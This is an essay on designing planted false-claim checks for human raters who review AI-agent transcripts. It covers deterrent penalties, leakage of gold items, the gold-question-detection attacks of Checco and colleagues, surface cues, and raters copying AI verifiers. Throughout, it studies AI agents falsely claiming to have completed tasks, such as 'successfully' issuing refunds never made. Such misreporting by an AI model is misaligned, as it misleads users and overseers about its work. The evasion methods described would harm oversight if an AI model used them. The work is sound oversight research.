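Moving from strict to middling catches two more false claims and wrongly rejects 24 more true ones. The next step also catches two more, but wrongly rejects another 61. Whether either step is worthwhile depends on how much harm an approved false claim does. If the higher share instead makes raters open tool calls they used to skip, they can catch more false claims without wrongly rejecting more true ones. The organiser can use controls to tell these two outcomes apart.

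A measured hit rate therefore applies only to a queue with roughly the same share of planted items. An organiser who plants 20% of the queue for a month and then stops can't assume that raters will keep catching false claims at the same rate.

### What raters learn from planted items

Planted false claims can easily outnumber natural ones. If a fraction *q* of live claims are false and planted false claims make up a fraction *s* of the queue, the planted ones account for *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*) of the false claims a rater sees. If 2% of live claims are false and 5% of the queue is planted, with a false claim in every planted item, that share is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02), or about 72%.

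| Planted share | Planted items as a share of all false claims, without controls | With one control for each planted false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 20% |
| 5% | 72% | 57% |
| 10% | 85% | 74% |
| 20% | 93% | 86% |

Raters will therefore get their idea of what a false claim looks like mainly from the items the organiser chooses to plant, especially if they get feedback only on those items. Becker and colleagues found that this can limit the benefit of planting. When students searched for both Ts and Os but all the planted targets were one kind, they got better at finding that kind and no better at finding the other. In a further experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at letters resembling the target planted more often and did not inspect more letters overall, which may explain the result.

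By analogy, if every planted false claim involves a command that the agent never sent, raters may learn to look for missing commands and still overlook other failures, such as a booking made for the wrong date. The hit rate on planted items would then overstate how well raters catch false claims in general, because the planting had trained them to spot the only kind of failure it measured. Planting the same mix of failures that occurs in live transcripts reduces this problem.

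An organiser could also try to leave the share of false claims in the queue unchanged. Epping and colleagues recommend using separate sets for monitoring and training. The monitoring set has the same share of positives as live work, while the organiser chooses the mix in the training set to counter known biases. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) advises drawing questions with known answers from the same distribution as the rest, and suggests using between a few tens and a hundred of them.

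Those two pieces of advice are hard to combine when false claims are rare. At a rate of 2%, a matched set of 100 planted items would contain only two false claims. Collecting 100 judgments of false claims would take 5,000 planted ratings, or 833 hours at 10 minutes each. That is unrealistic for one rater but possible for a pool of 50, at about 17 hours each. The pooled judgments would show how well the group performs when false claims are as rare as in ordinary work. A separate set with more false claims could then identify individuals who don't check.

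### When skipping a check stops paying

Planted items can also deter raters from skipping checks. Suppose skipping saves a rater time worth *v* dollars. Planted false claims make up a fraction *s* of the queue, a rater who skips the check approves a fraction *m* of them, and each such miss costs the rater *P* dollars. The expected loss from skipping one check is *s* × *m* × *P*, so skipping doesn't pay if:

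*s* × *m* × *P* > *v*

If a check takes 10 minutes and the rater's time is worth $30 an hour, skipping it saves $5. If 5% of items are planted and a rater who skips the check has a 90% chance of missing a planted item, the penalty for missing one has to exceed $5 / (0.05 × 0.90), or about $111, before skipping costs the rater more than it saves on average.

This slightly understates the penalty required, because careful raters miss some planted items too, and only the added risk of a miss deters skipping. If a careful rater would miss 20%, skipping adds only 70 percentage points to the chance of a miss, and the penalty has to exceed $143.

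| Planted false claims as a share of the queue | Penalty needed if careful raters miss none | If careful raters miss 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $556 | $714 |
| 2.5% | $222 | $286 |
| 5% | $111 | $143 |
| 10% | $56 | $71 |
| 20% | $28 | $36 |

The share in this table excludes controls, because a rater who approves everything gets them right. If half the planted items are controls, a 5% planted share corresponds to the 2.5% row, and the required penalty doubles.

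Withholding pay for a small batch may not be enough to deter raters from skipping checks. *Swift Linked Data Miner* included one test question in each set and withheld pay for the other answers if the worker got it wrong. If a rater gets ten transcripts at $5 each, one of them with a planted false claim, missing that claim forfeits the $45 for the other nine. Skipping one check at random then has an expected cost of 0.10 × 0.90 × $45, or about $4, which is less than the $5 it saves.

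Losing future work is a much larger penalty. If dismissal would cost a rater $3,000 and each miss raises the chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points, a miss costs $300 on average. That would deter skipping in every row of the table except the first. But honest raters would also be penalized. If 5% of transcripts contain a planted false claim and the penalty for missing one is $143, a careful rater who misses 20% of the planted claims would lose an average of $1.43 per transcript, more than a quarter of the $5 fee.

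The formula assumes that raters know the planted share and weigh effort and risk accurately. In practice, their beliefs about the share matter more than its true value. A rater who thinks 1% of the queue is planted may skip checks even if the real figure is 10%.

### Fixed, random and adaptive shares

The spacing of planted items can affect raters even when the average share stays the same. A fixed schedule, such as exactly one planted item in every 20 transcripts, makes scores easy to compare because each rater sees the same number of planted items. But a rater who knows the schedule and recognises the planted item when it comes third in a set of 20 can skip checks on the next 17 without risk of missing another.

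Random placement removes that opportunity. If every transcript has a 5% chance of being planted, that chance stays the same whatever the rater has just seen. The drawback is that some raters will see more planted items than others. Over 400 transcripts, a rater would see 20 on average, but anywhere from about 12 to 28 would be common. The organiser can add a few items at random times for raters who have had too few.

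With an adaptive share, the organiser plants more items when they know little about a rater or doubt the rater's work. Figure Eight used a simple version, starting with a quiz made up entirely of test questions and then planting a much lower share. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) advises that an entry test should cover every kind of question in the job and be too hard to pass without fully understanding the instructions. But an entry test alone can't show whether a rater will keep checking.

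The square-root rule that Liu, Steyvers and Ihler derived for control questions also supports a share that falls over time. Under this rule, planted items make up 10% of the queue for someone who rates 100 items, 5% for 400 and 2% for 2,500. The rule doesn't guarantee enough planted items to judge an individual rater or deter skipping.

A new rater's early answers are especially informative because we don't yet know whether the rater is careful. Suppose one new rater in five never checks and misses 90% of planted false claims, while the others check and miss 20%. If a new rater misses the first planted claim, the probability that they never check rises from 20% to about 53%. If they catch it, the probability falls to about 3%.

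| Result so far | Chance that the rater never checks |
|---|---|
| No planted false claims yet | 20% |
| Caught the first one | 3% |
| Missed the first one | 53% |
| Missed the first two | 84% |
| Missed the first three | 96% |

If half the planted items are controls, a rater whose queue is 5% planted items will review an average of 120 transcripts, or 20 hours of work, to see three planted false claims. At 20%, the average falls to 30 transcripts, or 5 hours. A high initial share therefore limits how many live claims a careless newcomer can approve before the organiser notices.

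Adaptive shares make raters' scores harder to compare, though. Raters who get more planted items also see more false claims, which may itself raise both their hit rate and their false-alarm rate. Scores are easiest to compare over periods when all raters had the same share of planted items.

A high share can also keep affecting raters after it drops. Wolfe found that right after a block with feedback and 50% melanomas, people were more likely to report melanoma in the next block. The effect was as strong in the second half of the later block as in the first, and did not depend on how long people waited between blocks. An entry test with feedback and many false claims may therefore leave new raters more alert to false claims, but also more likely to reject true ones.

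A reasonable starting design, which nobody has yet tested on agent transcripts, would give new raters an entry set of ten planted false claims and ten controls, then a 20% planted share for their first 100 transcripts. After that, the share could fall to a random 5%, half of it controls, and return to 20% for anyone who misses two planted false claims in a row. A careful rater who misses 20% of planted false claims will miss both of any two in a row 4% of the time, so some careful raters will trigger the increase by chance. Two misses should therefore lead only to extra planted items, which will soon show whether the misses were bad luck. The share should never fall to zero, even for the best raters, because that would remove the deterrent.

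## Can raters spot planted items because the same ones keep coming back?

Planted items deter raters from skipping checks only if raters can't tell which items are planted, and repetition can reveal them. Preparing and verifying an item takes so much work that most organisers will use each one many times. A planted transcript may therefore go to dozens of raters, while a live one goes to one or a few. If several raters compare notes and find they have all seen the same transcript, it is probably planted.

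Google's patent application *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes how a worker who learns the answers to a fixed set of gold questions can get all of them right, answer everything else at random and still look perfect.

Under Figure Eight's default settings, each worker takes an entry quiz of ten gold questions and then sees one gold question on each page of ten. The number of times a gold question appears can vary widely with how many pages each worker completes. Suppose a job has 2,000 live tasks and 100 gold questions, and three workers answer each live task. If every worker stops after one page, the job needs about 667 workers, and the average gold question appears 73 times. If every worker completes nine pages, it still appears about 14 times.

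### An attack that counts repetitions

*All That Glitters Is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) describes how workers could automate the comparison. Each worker installs a browser extension that turns every task into a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the task's text. Similar texts have similar fingerprints, so tasks still match after small changes of wording. The extension sends only the fingerprints, not the task text or the worker's answers, to a shared server, which counts how often each task has turned up. Counts grow faster for gold questions than for live tasks, and once the two groups separate, the server can show workers how likely each task is to be gold.

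The same researchers tested the idea at length in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020). They began with a mathematical model of the Figure Eight job above, in which gold questions equal to 5% of the live tasks are added. They report that after 50 workers have taken part, the system recognises a gold question more than 99.9% of the time. That figure is hard to reproduce from their description. Under their rule, the system recognises a gold question only after it has appeared more often than any live task will, which here means at least four times. If each worker completes one page, a direct calculation gives about 81% after 50 workers and 99.7% after 100. Either way, the system identifies nearly all the gold questions long before a job with several hundred workers ends.

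Checco and colleagues then simulated the attack on the logs of two real jobs in which workers had classified sentences from political texts. In the simulation, workers spent time only on questions the system flagged as gold, and guessed the answers to any gold questions it missed. The platform would have removed anyone whose accuracy on gold questions fell below 70%.

| | First job | Second job |
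|---|---|---|
| Answers in the log | 29,594 | 76,183 |
| Workers | 336 | 230 |
| Gold share of the questions | 12.4%, or 4.4% after the researchers removed some | 4.3% |
| Average accuracy under attack | Above 70% throughout | Above 70%, about 4% lower than in the real log |
| Time workers needed once the system had enough data | As little as one fifth of the original | About half of the original |

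Savings in the first job were largest when the gold share was low or when few workers answered each live question. With a 12.4% gold share, the system took longer to become precise, but average accuracy never fell below the threshold.

These results assume that every worker takes part in the attack. If only some do, the server records fewer repetitions. Checco and colleagues estimate that when one worker in ten colludes, the group knows at most as much at the end of the job as it would have known a tenth of the way through if everyone had colluded. The colluders would then save a negligible amount of time. The simulations therefore show how much information repetition can leak, but they don't predict how much cheating a typical project should expect.

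### What workers did when they knew which questions were gold

Workers who can identify gold questions won't necessarily neglect the others. In an experiment by Checco and colleagues, 244 workers from 46 countries read product reviews and decided whether each one mentioned a problem with size or fit. One of the five questions on each page was gold. Some workers saw a coloured box around every gold question, while a control group saw no marks.

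Average accuracy per page was 87.3% with the marks, compared with 79.4% in the control group. Workers spent longer on the marked questions, but the total time per page did not change significantly. The first three pages gave workers a chance to find out whether the marks were reliable. After those pages, accuracy on the unmarked questions was 92%, compared with 64% in the control group. Checco and colleagues suggest that workers may have concentrated better because they no longer worried about hidden tests.

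In another version, the extension marked a third of the gold questions with high confidence, marked a third with low confidence and missed the rest. Time and accuracy per page were then indistinguishable from the control group's, perhaps because workers didn't trust the marks.

This is encouraging, but the workers had little to gain from neglecting the unmarked questions. Each question took seconds, and at $30 an hour, 20 seconds of work is worth 17 cents. The workers also knew that the people paying them had supplied the extension, which may have made them more careful.

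Skipping a ten-minute check saves $5 at the same wage. Suppose 5 of every 100 transcripts contain planted false claims, and a rater recognises four of the five. The rater checks those four properly and glances at the other 96 for a minute each, finishing the batch in about 2 hours and 16 minutes instead of nearly 17 hours. If the rater catches 95% of the recognised false claims and 10% of the others, the measured hit rate is 78%, close to that of a careful rater who catches 80% of all false claims, even though the first rater catches only 10% in live work.

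Recognition also weakens the deterrent. Only one of the 96 remaining transcripts is planted, so the chance that a skipped one is a test falls from 5% to about 1%. Under the earlier calculation's assumptions, the penalty needed to make skipping unprofitable rises from $111 to $533.

Some workers would refuse to use the gold detector. Bates, Gerakopoulou and Checco interviewed 20 American crowd workers about it for *Addressing labour exploitation in the data science pipeline* (2023). Four were mostly positive, nine had mixed feelings and seven were mostly negative. Some called it cheating, and several worried that it would damage the data. Other workers had expelled one interviewee from their online forum for writing a similar script. The interviewees may have been guarded, since the researchers paid them through Amazon's crowdsourcing platform and could see their worker IDs. But a few users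 would still be enough to harm a small project, because each can neglect hundreds of live transcripts.

### Do data workers share test items?

No published investigation appears to have documented raters sharing planted agent transcripts with each other, but there is good evidence that people doing similar work share other information about their tasks.

The clearest measurements come from psychology studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Edlund, Lange and colleagues (2017), in *Participant Crosstalk*, read a week of posts on three forums for Mechanical Turk workers. The posts discussed 278 studies, and for 87 of them someone appeared to have revealed a key detail, such as what the researchers were really testing. Forum users discussed studies because they wanted to know which ones paid well and how to qualify, and raters on the same project have similar reasons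 to talk.

Workers who label data for AI companies trade advice too. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *28.03.24 Big Tech* (2024), people who did tasks for the data company Toloka used Facebook and forums to share tips on finishing quickly, and some posted instructional videos on YouTube. They could have shared test questions in the same places, though none of this shows that they did.

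An organiser usually avoids showing anyone the same planted item twice by keeping a record for each account. That works only if each account belongs to a different person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on Outlier, a platform where people do AI training work. One WhatsApp group for this trade had about 1,000 members, and a man who claimed to manage a team of workers complained that the platform had blocked 40 of his accounts. A team like that could meet the same planted transcript many times, even if no account received it twice.

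Planted items can also leak without raters sharing them. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI, the company behind Outlier, left confidential project files and lists of contractors in public Google Docs. If such a file listed the planted items, it would expose all of them at once.

Asking people not to share details of a task may help. Edlund and colleagues gave two groups of 200 workers the same survey and asked one group not to post about it for a month. Over the next week, the researchers found eight comments about the survey from the other group and none from the group they had asked. One person could have written all eight, and the researchers could not see private messages. But the request takes almost no effort, and an organiser can add it to the raters' instructions without revealing which items are planted.

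### How large the pool has to be

A rater needs no browser extension to recognise a transcript that colleagues have described. Suppose each of *m* colleagues has seen *n* items, drawn at random from a pool of *N*. The chance that at least one of them has seen a given item is:

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*m*

If ten colleagues have each seen 100 items from a pool of 200, the chance that at least one of them has seen a given item is 99.9%. With a pool of 2,000, it falls to 40%.

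| Planted items in the pool | Seen by at least one of 2 colleagues | By at least one of 10 | By at least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 75% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 500 | 36% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 65% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 40% | 92% |
| 5,000 | 4% | 18% | 64% |

These are upper limits on recognition, because a colleague who has seen an item must also remember and mention it. A small group of friends learns little about a pool of 2,000 items, but a forum that all the raters use could expose most of it.

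Repetition is weaker evidence that a transcript is planted when live transcripts also repeat. If each live transcript goes to only one rater, any transcript that two raters have seen must be planted. But if a project has 50 raters and gives each live transcript to three of them, there is a 37% chance that at least one of a rater's ten colleagues has seen it once the other two have finished. The chance for a planted item from a pool of 2,000 is almost the same, at 40%, so a rater who learns that a colleague has seen a transcript can infer very little about whether it is planted.

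With a pool of 200, the ten colleagues could easily tell planted items from live ones, because on average five of them would have seen each planted item, while at most two could have seen any live one.

An organiser can therefore aim for a pool in which planted items repeat no more often than live ones:

pool size = number of raters × planted items per rater / ratings per live item

If each planted item is shown to as many raters as a live transcript, 50 raters who each see 100 planted items need a pool of about 1,670 items when three people rate each transcript, and 5,000 when only one does. If an expert needs half an hour to verify each item, the smaller pool takes about 830 hours and the larger one 2,500.

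Scoring the 50 raters as a group takes much less work, because 200 judgments are enough for a useful hit rate. The organiser could use 200 different false claims once each, which would take 100 hours plus the time for controls. An organiser who can't produce a large pool may have to choose between scoring individuals with items that could leak and scoring only the group with items that nobody has seen.

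Entry tests need their own pool of gold items. Every newcomer takes an entry test, usually knowing it is a test, so those items will become familiar first. If the organiser also plants them in the ordinary queue, raters may recognise them from their own test or from hearing about someone else's.

### How well people remember a transcript

Raters may also remember an item they have rated before, for instance if the organiser shows it again to check whether their judgment has changed. Radiology researchers face this problem when they ask the same doctors to read the same scans twice. *Bringing light to the reading room* cites a 2011 study that found clear recognition of images shown again after a short time, and its own researchers waited more than six months between readings. The review *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* considers a gap of seven weeks adequate.

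Raters may remember transcripts longer than scans, because a transcript tells a story about a particular customer and problem, which a scan rarely does. It often includes odd details too, such as a refund of $686. Transcripts are also easy to describe, and a colleague who hears "the airline one where it never sends the update" can recognise the item and know the verdict. The browser extension shared only the probability that a question was gold, so its users still had to work out the answer, whereas raters who share verdicts save each other the full ten minutes of work.

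But someone who has read 1,000 airline conversations may confuse one refund with another. Nobody appears to have measured how well raters recognise agent transcripts after weeks or months, so seven weeks is best treated as a minimum, and it is safer never to show a rater the same planted item twice.

### Which countermeasures work

In *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2019), Checco and colleagues say the most common defences against their attack are ineffective in practice. Some may work better for rating transcripts, because the projects are smaller and each check takes longer.

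A larger pool slows the attack. In the mathematical model, if gold questions make up more than 16% of the job and the average worker answers 30 questions, the system recognises fewer than 20% of the gold questions after a quarter of the work. But Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the gold share from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the job. An organiser of transcript ratings can keep the gold share the same by enlarging the pool and using each item less often. This adds no rating time, but the organiser still has to verify the extra items.

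**Showing the least-seen items first** made almost no difference when Checco and colleagues repeated their simulation with this rule. Average accuracy changed by less than 2.5% and time by only seconds. The rule spreads repetitions evenly over the pool but doesn't reduce their number. It is still worth using with transcripts because it prevents a few items from being shown more often by chance and becoming widely known among raters.

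**Generated variants** help only if they differ enough. The fingerprints match near-copies, so programmatic gold with a few changed words would still be detected. Checco and colleagues consider questions that are always different an ideal solution, but expect them to take careful and costly design. People can recognise variants too. If the organiser changes the customer's name and the refund from $686 to $412, a rater who has heard about the agent that never sent the update may still recognise the story. A new run on a different task is much safer, but the organiser has to verify the new run too.

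**Timing analysis** can identify raters who spend much longer on planted items than on live ones. It can wrongly flag people who are fast, or who take extra care when they suspect a test but still rate the other items properly. Raters can defeat it by leaving several tasks open at once. With transcripts, the software can also record which tool outputs a rater opened, which is harder to fake by leaving a task open. The organiser should compare planted and live transcripts of similar length, and treat a large difference as a reason to audit the rater's live work, not as proof of cheating.

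**Repeating live items** makes repetition a weaker sign that an item is planted. If planted items fill 5% of the queue and each goes to ten raters, the organiser can fill another 5% with live transcripts that also go to ten raters each. Half of the repeated transcripts are then live. Nine of every ten ratings of these live transcripts are extra, which takes about 4.5% of the rating time, but they also show which transcripts raters disagree on. This method wouldn't help once raters share verdicts with each other, and nobody appears to have tested it.

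### When to retire an item

Google's patent application proposes removing a gold item after a set time or a set number of showings. For transcripts, the number of showings is probably the better guide, since raters can't leak an item they haven't seen. The limit largely determines how many new items the project needs.

If 50 raters each work 30 hours a week and see nine planted items in that time, the project has 450 showings a week. If the organiser retires each item after three showings, the project needs 150 new items a week. An expert who takes half an hour to verify each one would spend 75 hours a week on this, equal to 5% of the raters' 1,500 hours. A limit of ten showings would reduce this to 45 items and about 23 hours.

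Google's application also suggests drawing replacements from live tasks on which reliable workers agree, which would take little extra work. That would be dangerous for transcripts, because a false claim convincing enough to fool several good raters would enter the pool as a control item.

To check whether planted items are leaking, the organiser can split a new batch at random, plant one half and store the other. A few months later, raters get items from both halves during the same weeks, and nobody sees an item they have rated before. The halves should be equally difficult, so if raters catch the false claims more often in the used half, that suggests they have heard about those items.

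The earlier formula for recognised items then gives the fraction *c* that raters recognise, where *h*₁ is the hit rate on the reserve items and *h*₂ the hit rate on the used ones:

*c* = (*h*₂ − *h*₁) / (1 − *h*₁)

With hit rates of 70% on reserve items and 82% on used ones, *c* is 40%. If each rate comes from 200 judgments, the margin of error on the 12-point difference is about 8 points, so the true fraction could be anywhere from about 12% to 68%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the used items should be removed.

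## Can raters spot planted items by how they look, without checking the work?

Repetition gives an item away only to raters who have seen it or heard about it. Other features can give away a transcript that is new to the rater, even if the rater opens none of its tool outputs. The rater may recognise that the organiser planted it, for instance because the flights in it are two years old. Or the rater may not suspect a test but still guess that the agent's claim is false, for instance because the final report sounds too insistent.

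A rater who recognises the planted items can check those and skim everything else. If the organiser plants no controls, the rater can reject the planted items without reading them.

Guessing from an item's appearance that a claim is false does less harm if live false claims carry the same cue. A rater who relies on the cue will then catch some of those too, and the score on planted items will partly reflect this ability. If the cue is stronger in planted items than in live ones, the score overstates how well the rater catches live false claims. Guessing also fails on false claims that look ordinary, which most need a careful rater.

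| Surface cue | How it could look in the airline example | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|
| An older model's style | The agent apologises in every message, which the current agent never does | The item is planted |
| A benchmark's format | Every customer states the whole problem in one tidy paragraph | The item is planted |
| Odd dates | The customer books a flight for a day two years ago | The item is planted |
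| A gap left by editing | Step 14 is followed by step 16 | Someone edited the run, so the claim is probably false |
| Unusual length | The run has eight steps, while most live runs have 60 | The item is planted |
| An overconfident report | The agent says twice that it has "successfully" issued the refund | The claim is false |

If the agent never sent the command that changes the booking, the missing command is the evidence a rater should look for. A gap in the step numbers, such as a jump from 14 to 16, shows only that the organiser edited the transcript carelessly.

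An organiser who runs the current agent on tasks like those in the live queue can avoid most of the cues that mark an item as planted. Public transcripts carry an extra risk. Advani took the tau2-bench runs from a leaderboard that publishes them with their grades, so a rater who recognised the benchmark could look up the verdict.

### How much a program can guess from surface features

Nobody appears to have measured how well people can guess from appearance alone whether an agent's claim is true. But Advani trained simple programs to do this, and their results show how much a claim's appearance can reveal.

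Advani reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a program gives every transcript a suspicion score, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen transcript with a false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen one with a true claim, with ties counting as half. A program that guesses gets 0.5, and one that always scores false claims higher than true ones gets 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false claims are or on the score at which the program flags a transcript.

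Advani tested a classifier that counted words and two-word phrases on tau2-bench tasks that were not in its training data. It separated false claims from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.83. A simpler version scored 0.85, and a small language model that could use word order scored 0.83. The most informative phrases included "has been", "successfully" and "refund of". When the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the score rose to 0.94, partly because the classifier could learn details of tasks in which agents often made false claims.

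On AppWorld, the program saw only the sequence of the agent's actions, not its words. It told false claims from honest failures with an AUROC of 0.95. Agents typically read data repeatedly without changing anything before a false claim, whereas before an honest failure they often retried an order several times or kept working after they had already reported. The result doesn't show that a sequence of actions can separate false claims from true ones, which is a different problem.

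Length was an unreliable cue. On the easiest AppWorld tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made 23 calls on average, against 37 for those that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made more calls, 51 against 34.

Advani also reports a tau2-bench result in which the word-counting program flagged the most suspicious tenth of all transcripts. It caught 72% of the false claims, and half of the flagged transcripts were false alarms. Since about 7% of claims were false, the program wrongly flagged about 5% of the transcripts without false claims. A rater who could do the same by eye would get a good score without checking any work. But the catch rates Advani gives for different flagging levels imply an AUROC of roughly 0.9, so they probably come from the easier test with familiar tasks.

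The cues also differed between domains. When Advani trained the programs on retail conversations and tested them on airline ones, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest program's AUROC rose to 0.83. By analogy, raters may need to learn the right answer to many items before surface cues help them.

### Did the labels create the cues?

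Part of the tau2-bench result could be circular, because Advani applied a phrase filter to the closing messages of failed runs but not to those of successful ones. Some successful runs may well contain an excluded phrase such as "I cannot", for example when the agent rightly refused one of the customer's requests. A program could score well by learning which phrases the filter excluded, even if false and true claims read alike.

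Advani tried three controls. Removing the 30 most informative features lowered AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939. A program trained on everything except the closing message reached 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one trained on the closing message alone. On AppWorld, the labels came from a database field and the program received only actions, so the labels and its input had no text in common.

These controls make a purely circular result unlikely, but each has a limitation. Removing 30 features left well over a thousand others, some of which can substitute for those removed. The first two controls appear to use the easier test with familiar tasks, where the earlier part of a conversation can identify a task that often goes wrong. The AppWorld control has no circular labels, but it compares false claims with honest failures. A more direct control would apply the same phrase filter to the successful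 runs before training.

The same filter would help an organiser match controls to planted false claims. Without it, the false claims would contain "successfully" more often than the controls, because the organiser had searched for that word.

### Why AI judges did worse than word counts

The AI judges that Advani tested on the same conversations never exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, because they took confident wording as a sign of success. The word-counting programs had learned from labelled examples, which the judges lacked, that such wording often signals failure. A new rater is probably in a similar position to the judges, but a rater who has learned the true verdict on many planted items may come to resemble the trained programs.

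On AppWorld, the best judge reached only 0.54. Advani concludes that the judges mistook long, complicated activity for success. The score of one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell from 0.37 to 0.27 when its instructions included the task and a reminder that an agent can't change anything by reading data.

The AppWorld figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, then scored them on telling false claims from honest failures. The agent had failed in every run, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" each time and, if equally confident throughout, would have scored 0.5. The 0.65 on tau2-bench doesn't have this problem, because that test compared failed runs with successful ones.

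### Artificial-looking images at airports

The best evidence on whether artificial-looking items distort people's scores comes from airport baggage screening, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of bags and sometimes puts them in odd places. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) measured how often this happens in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* They first interviewed nine screeners, who described weapons that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at a strange angle to the objects around them. Some also mentioned scenes that no attacker would create, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

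Another 51 screeners then rated 600 projected images from their own airport, with at least 12 people rating each image. After correcting for the extra missed images in the sample, the researchers found visible artefacts in 24% of images and implausible scenes in 26%. About 34% had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% when the software projected the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it projected the threat into a bag or suitcase.

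These figures show how often screeners could notice something odd when asked to look for it, but not whether the oddities helped anyone find the threats. The ratings may also miss cues that screeners respond to but can't name.

The same researchers tested the effect on detection in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025). They showed the same 600 images to 83 other screeners in a simulated shift in which a quarter of the scans contained a threat. Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through another object were not, once the researchers controlled for other features of the image.

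Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest that an odd angle catches the screener's eye before the screener knows what the object is. A screener can notice that a bomb passes through a shoe only after finding the bomb. If the same holds for transcripts, a cue will inflate scores most when it appears early or draws attention to the error. For example, a strange date in the customer's first message could mark an item as planted before the rater opens anything. An inconsistency that only a careful reader notices may have little effect on scores.

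The overall effect was small. The researchers estimate that the airport's miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8% without threats at odd angles. Excluding uncluttered scans lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points, so unrealistically easy images probably inflated the scores far more than artefacts did. The study was correlational, and the estimate depends on the researchers' model of how image features affect one another.

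This is fairly reassuring for anyone who plants transcripts, but baggage screening differs from transcript rating in two ways that call for caution. A screener has only seconds per bag and gains little by looking for artefacts instead of weapons, whereas a rater who can spot planted transcripts can skip many ten-minute checks. A transcript also contains thousands of words in which a cue can appear.

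### Raters who hand the transcript to an AI model

Some raters may have software look for cues and evidence for them. Survey researchers met this problem first. They use attention checks, questions with an obvious right answer such as "please click Agree", to catch people who aren't reading. In *Attention Please* (2020), Pei, Mayer and colleagues reported that a program correctly answered about 76% of attention checks from real surveys. By 2025, an AI respondent that Westwood built for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* passed 99.8% of standard checks in 6,000 trials. In the experiments Panda, Chona and colleagues ran for *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys* (2026), three small open models passed every check.

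Raters can find the answer to an attention check in the check itself, but they have to search a planted transcript for evidence. Any evidence available to the rater is also available to a model given the same material.

No one knows how many raters use AI in this way, and the figures for surveys vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes and pasted text from 250 paid respondents in mid-2025. They suspected AI use in fewer than 10% of responses on the research platform Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm individual cases. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those, 44 had noticed AI use, most often from the writing style or because the worker finished unusually fast.

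Fully automated respondents seem to be rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study that found little sign of them on most platforms, but estimated that chatbots had completed 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk. Transcript raters may be more tempted to use a chatbot than survey respondents are, because pasting in a transcript takes seconds and checking it takes ten minutes or more. They are also harder to catch if they only have to answer yes or no, because there is no writing style to examine.

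If a rater copies a model's verdicts, the hit rate measures the model's performance. It may be good, but the organiser is paying for human work and could have run the model for much less. Copying also makes errors harder to correct. A majority vote of three raters who each independently catch 80% of false claims catches about 90%, but if all three copy a model that catches 80%, the vote still catches only 80%. And if the developer uses the ratings to test an AI judge, the judge will look accurate wherever it shares the mistakes of the model the raters copied.

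### What AI verifiers can do in 2026

The older judges in Advani's study are a poor guide to what raters can use now. Rosset and colleagues built a verifier for web-browsing agents that first writes criteria from the task alone. It then looks for the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and gives their contents precedence over what the agent says. The table compares this verifier with the much simpler judge that comes with WebVoyager, a set of web tasks. The first figure in each cell comes from 140 runs that in-house experts labelled, and the second from 106 that outside annotators labelled.

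| Judge | Failed runs it rejected | Successful runs it wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o | 55% / 40% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 | 90% / 72% | 44% / 18% |
| The new verifier with GPT-5.2 | 99% / 92% | 32% / 31% |

The new verifier agreed with the outside annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. It almost never accepted a failed run, but it rejected nearly a third of the runs that people had judged successful. Some of those rejections were probably right, since many of the annotators who changed their ratings after reading the verifier's reasoning changed them from success to failure.

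In a queue of 1,000 completion claims, 20 of them false, the verifier would catch about 18 false claims and wrongly reject about 300 true ones if the rates from the second set held. A rater who copied its verdicts would have an excellent hit rate, and only the control items would reveal the wrong rejections.

Most raters will not have such a verifier, which consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. A rater who pastes a transcript into a chatbot will probably get something closer to the simple judge. But all the runs came from one small agent, and models newer than GPT-5.2 may do better, so the organiser should test current models on the planted items instead of relying on these numbers.

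Running a few popular models on the planted items also makes copying easier to detect. Suppose a model misses 20 of 100 planted false claims, and a rater also misses 20. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about four misses. Some items are hard for everyone, so a somewhat larger overlap is normal, but 15 shared misses would be suspicious if other raters share only six or seven with the model.

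Controls that a model wrongly rejects are even more useful, because verifiers of this kind produce many of them. Once an expert has confirmed that the agent did the work, a careful rater should accept most of these items, while a rater who copies the model will reject nearly all of them. The organiser should leave them out of the ordinary false-alarm rate, because items chosen for the model's mistakes are unrepresentative. The test could also miss a rater who uses a different model.

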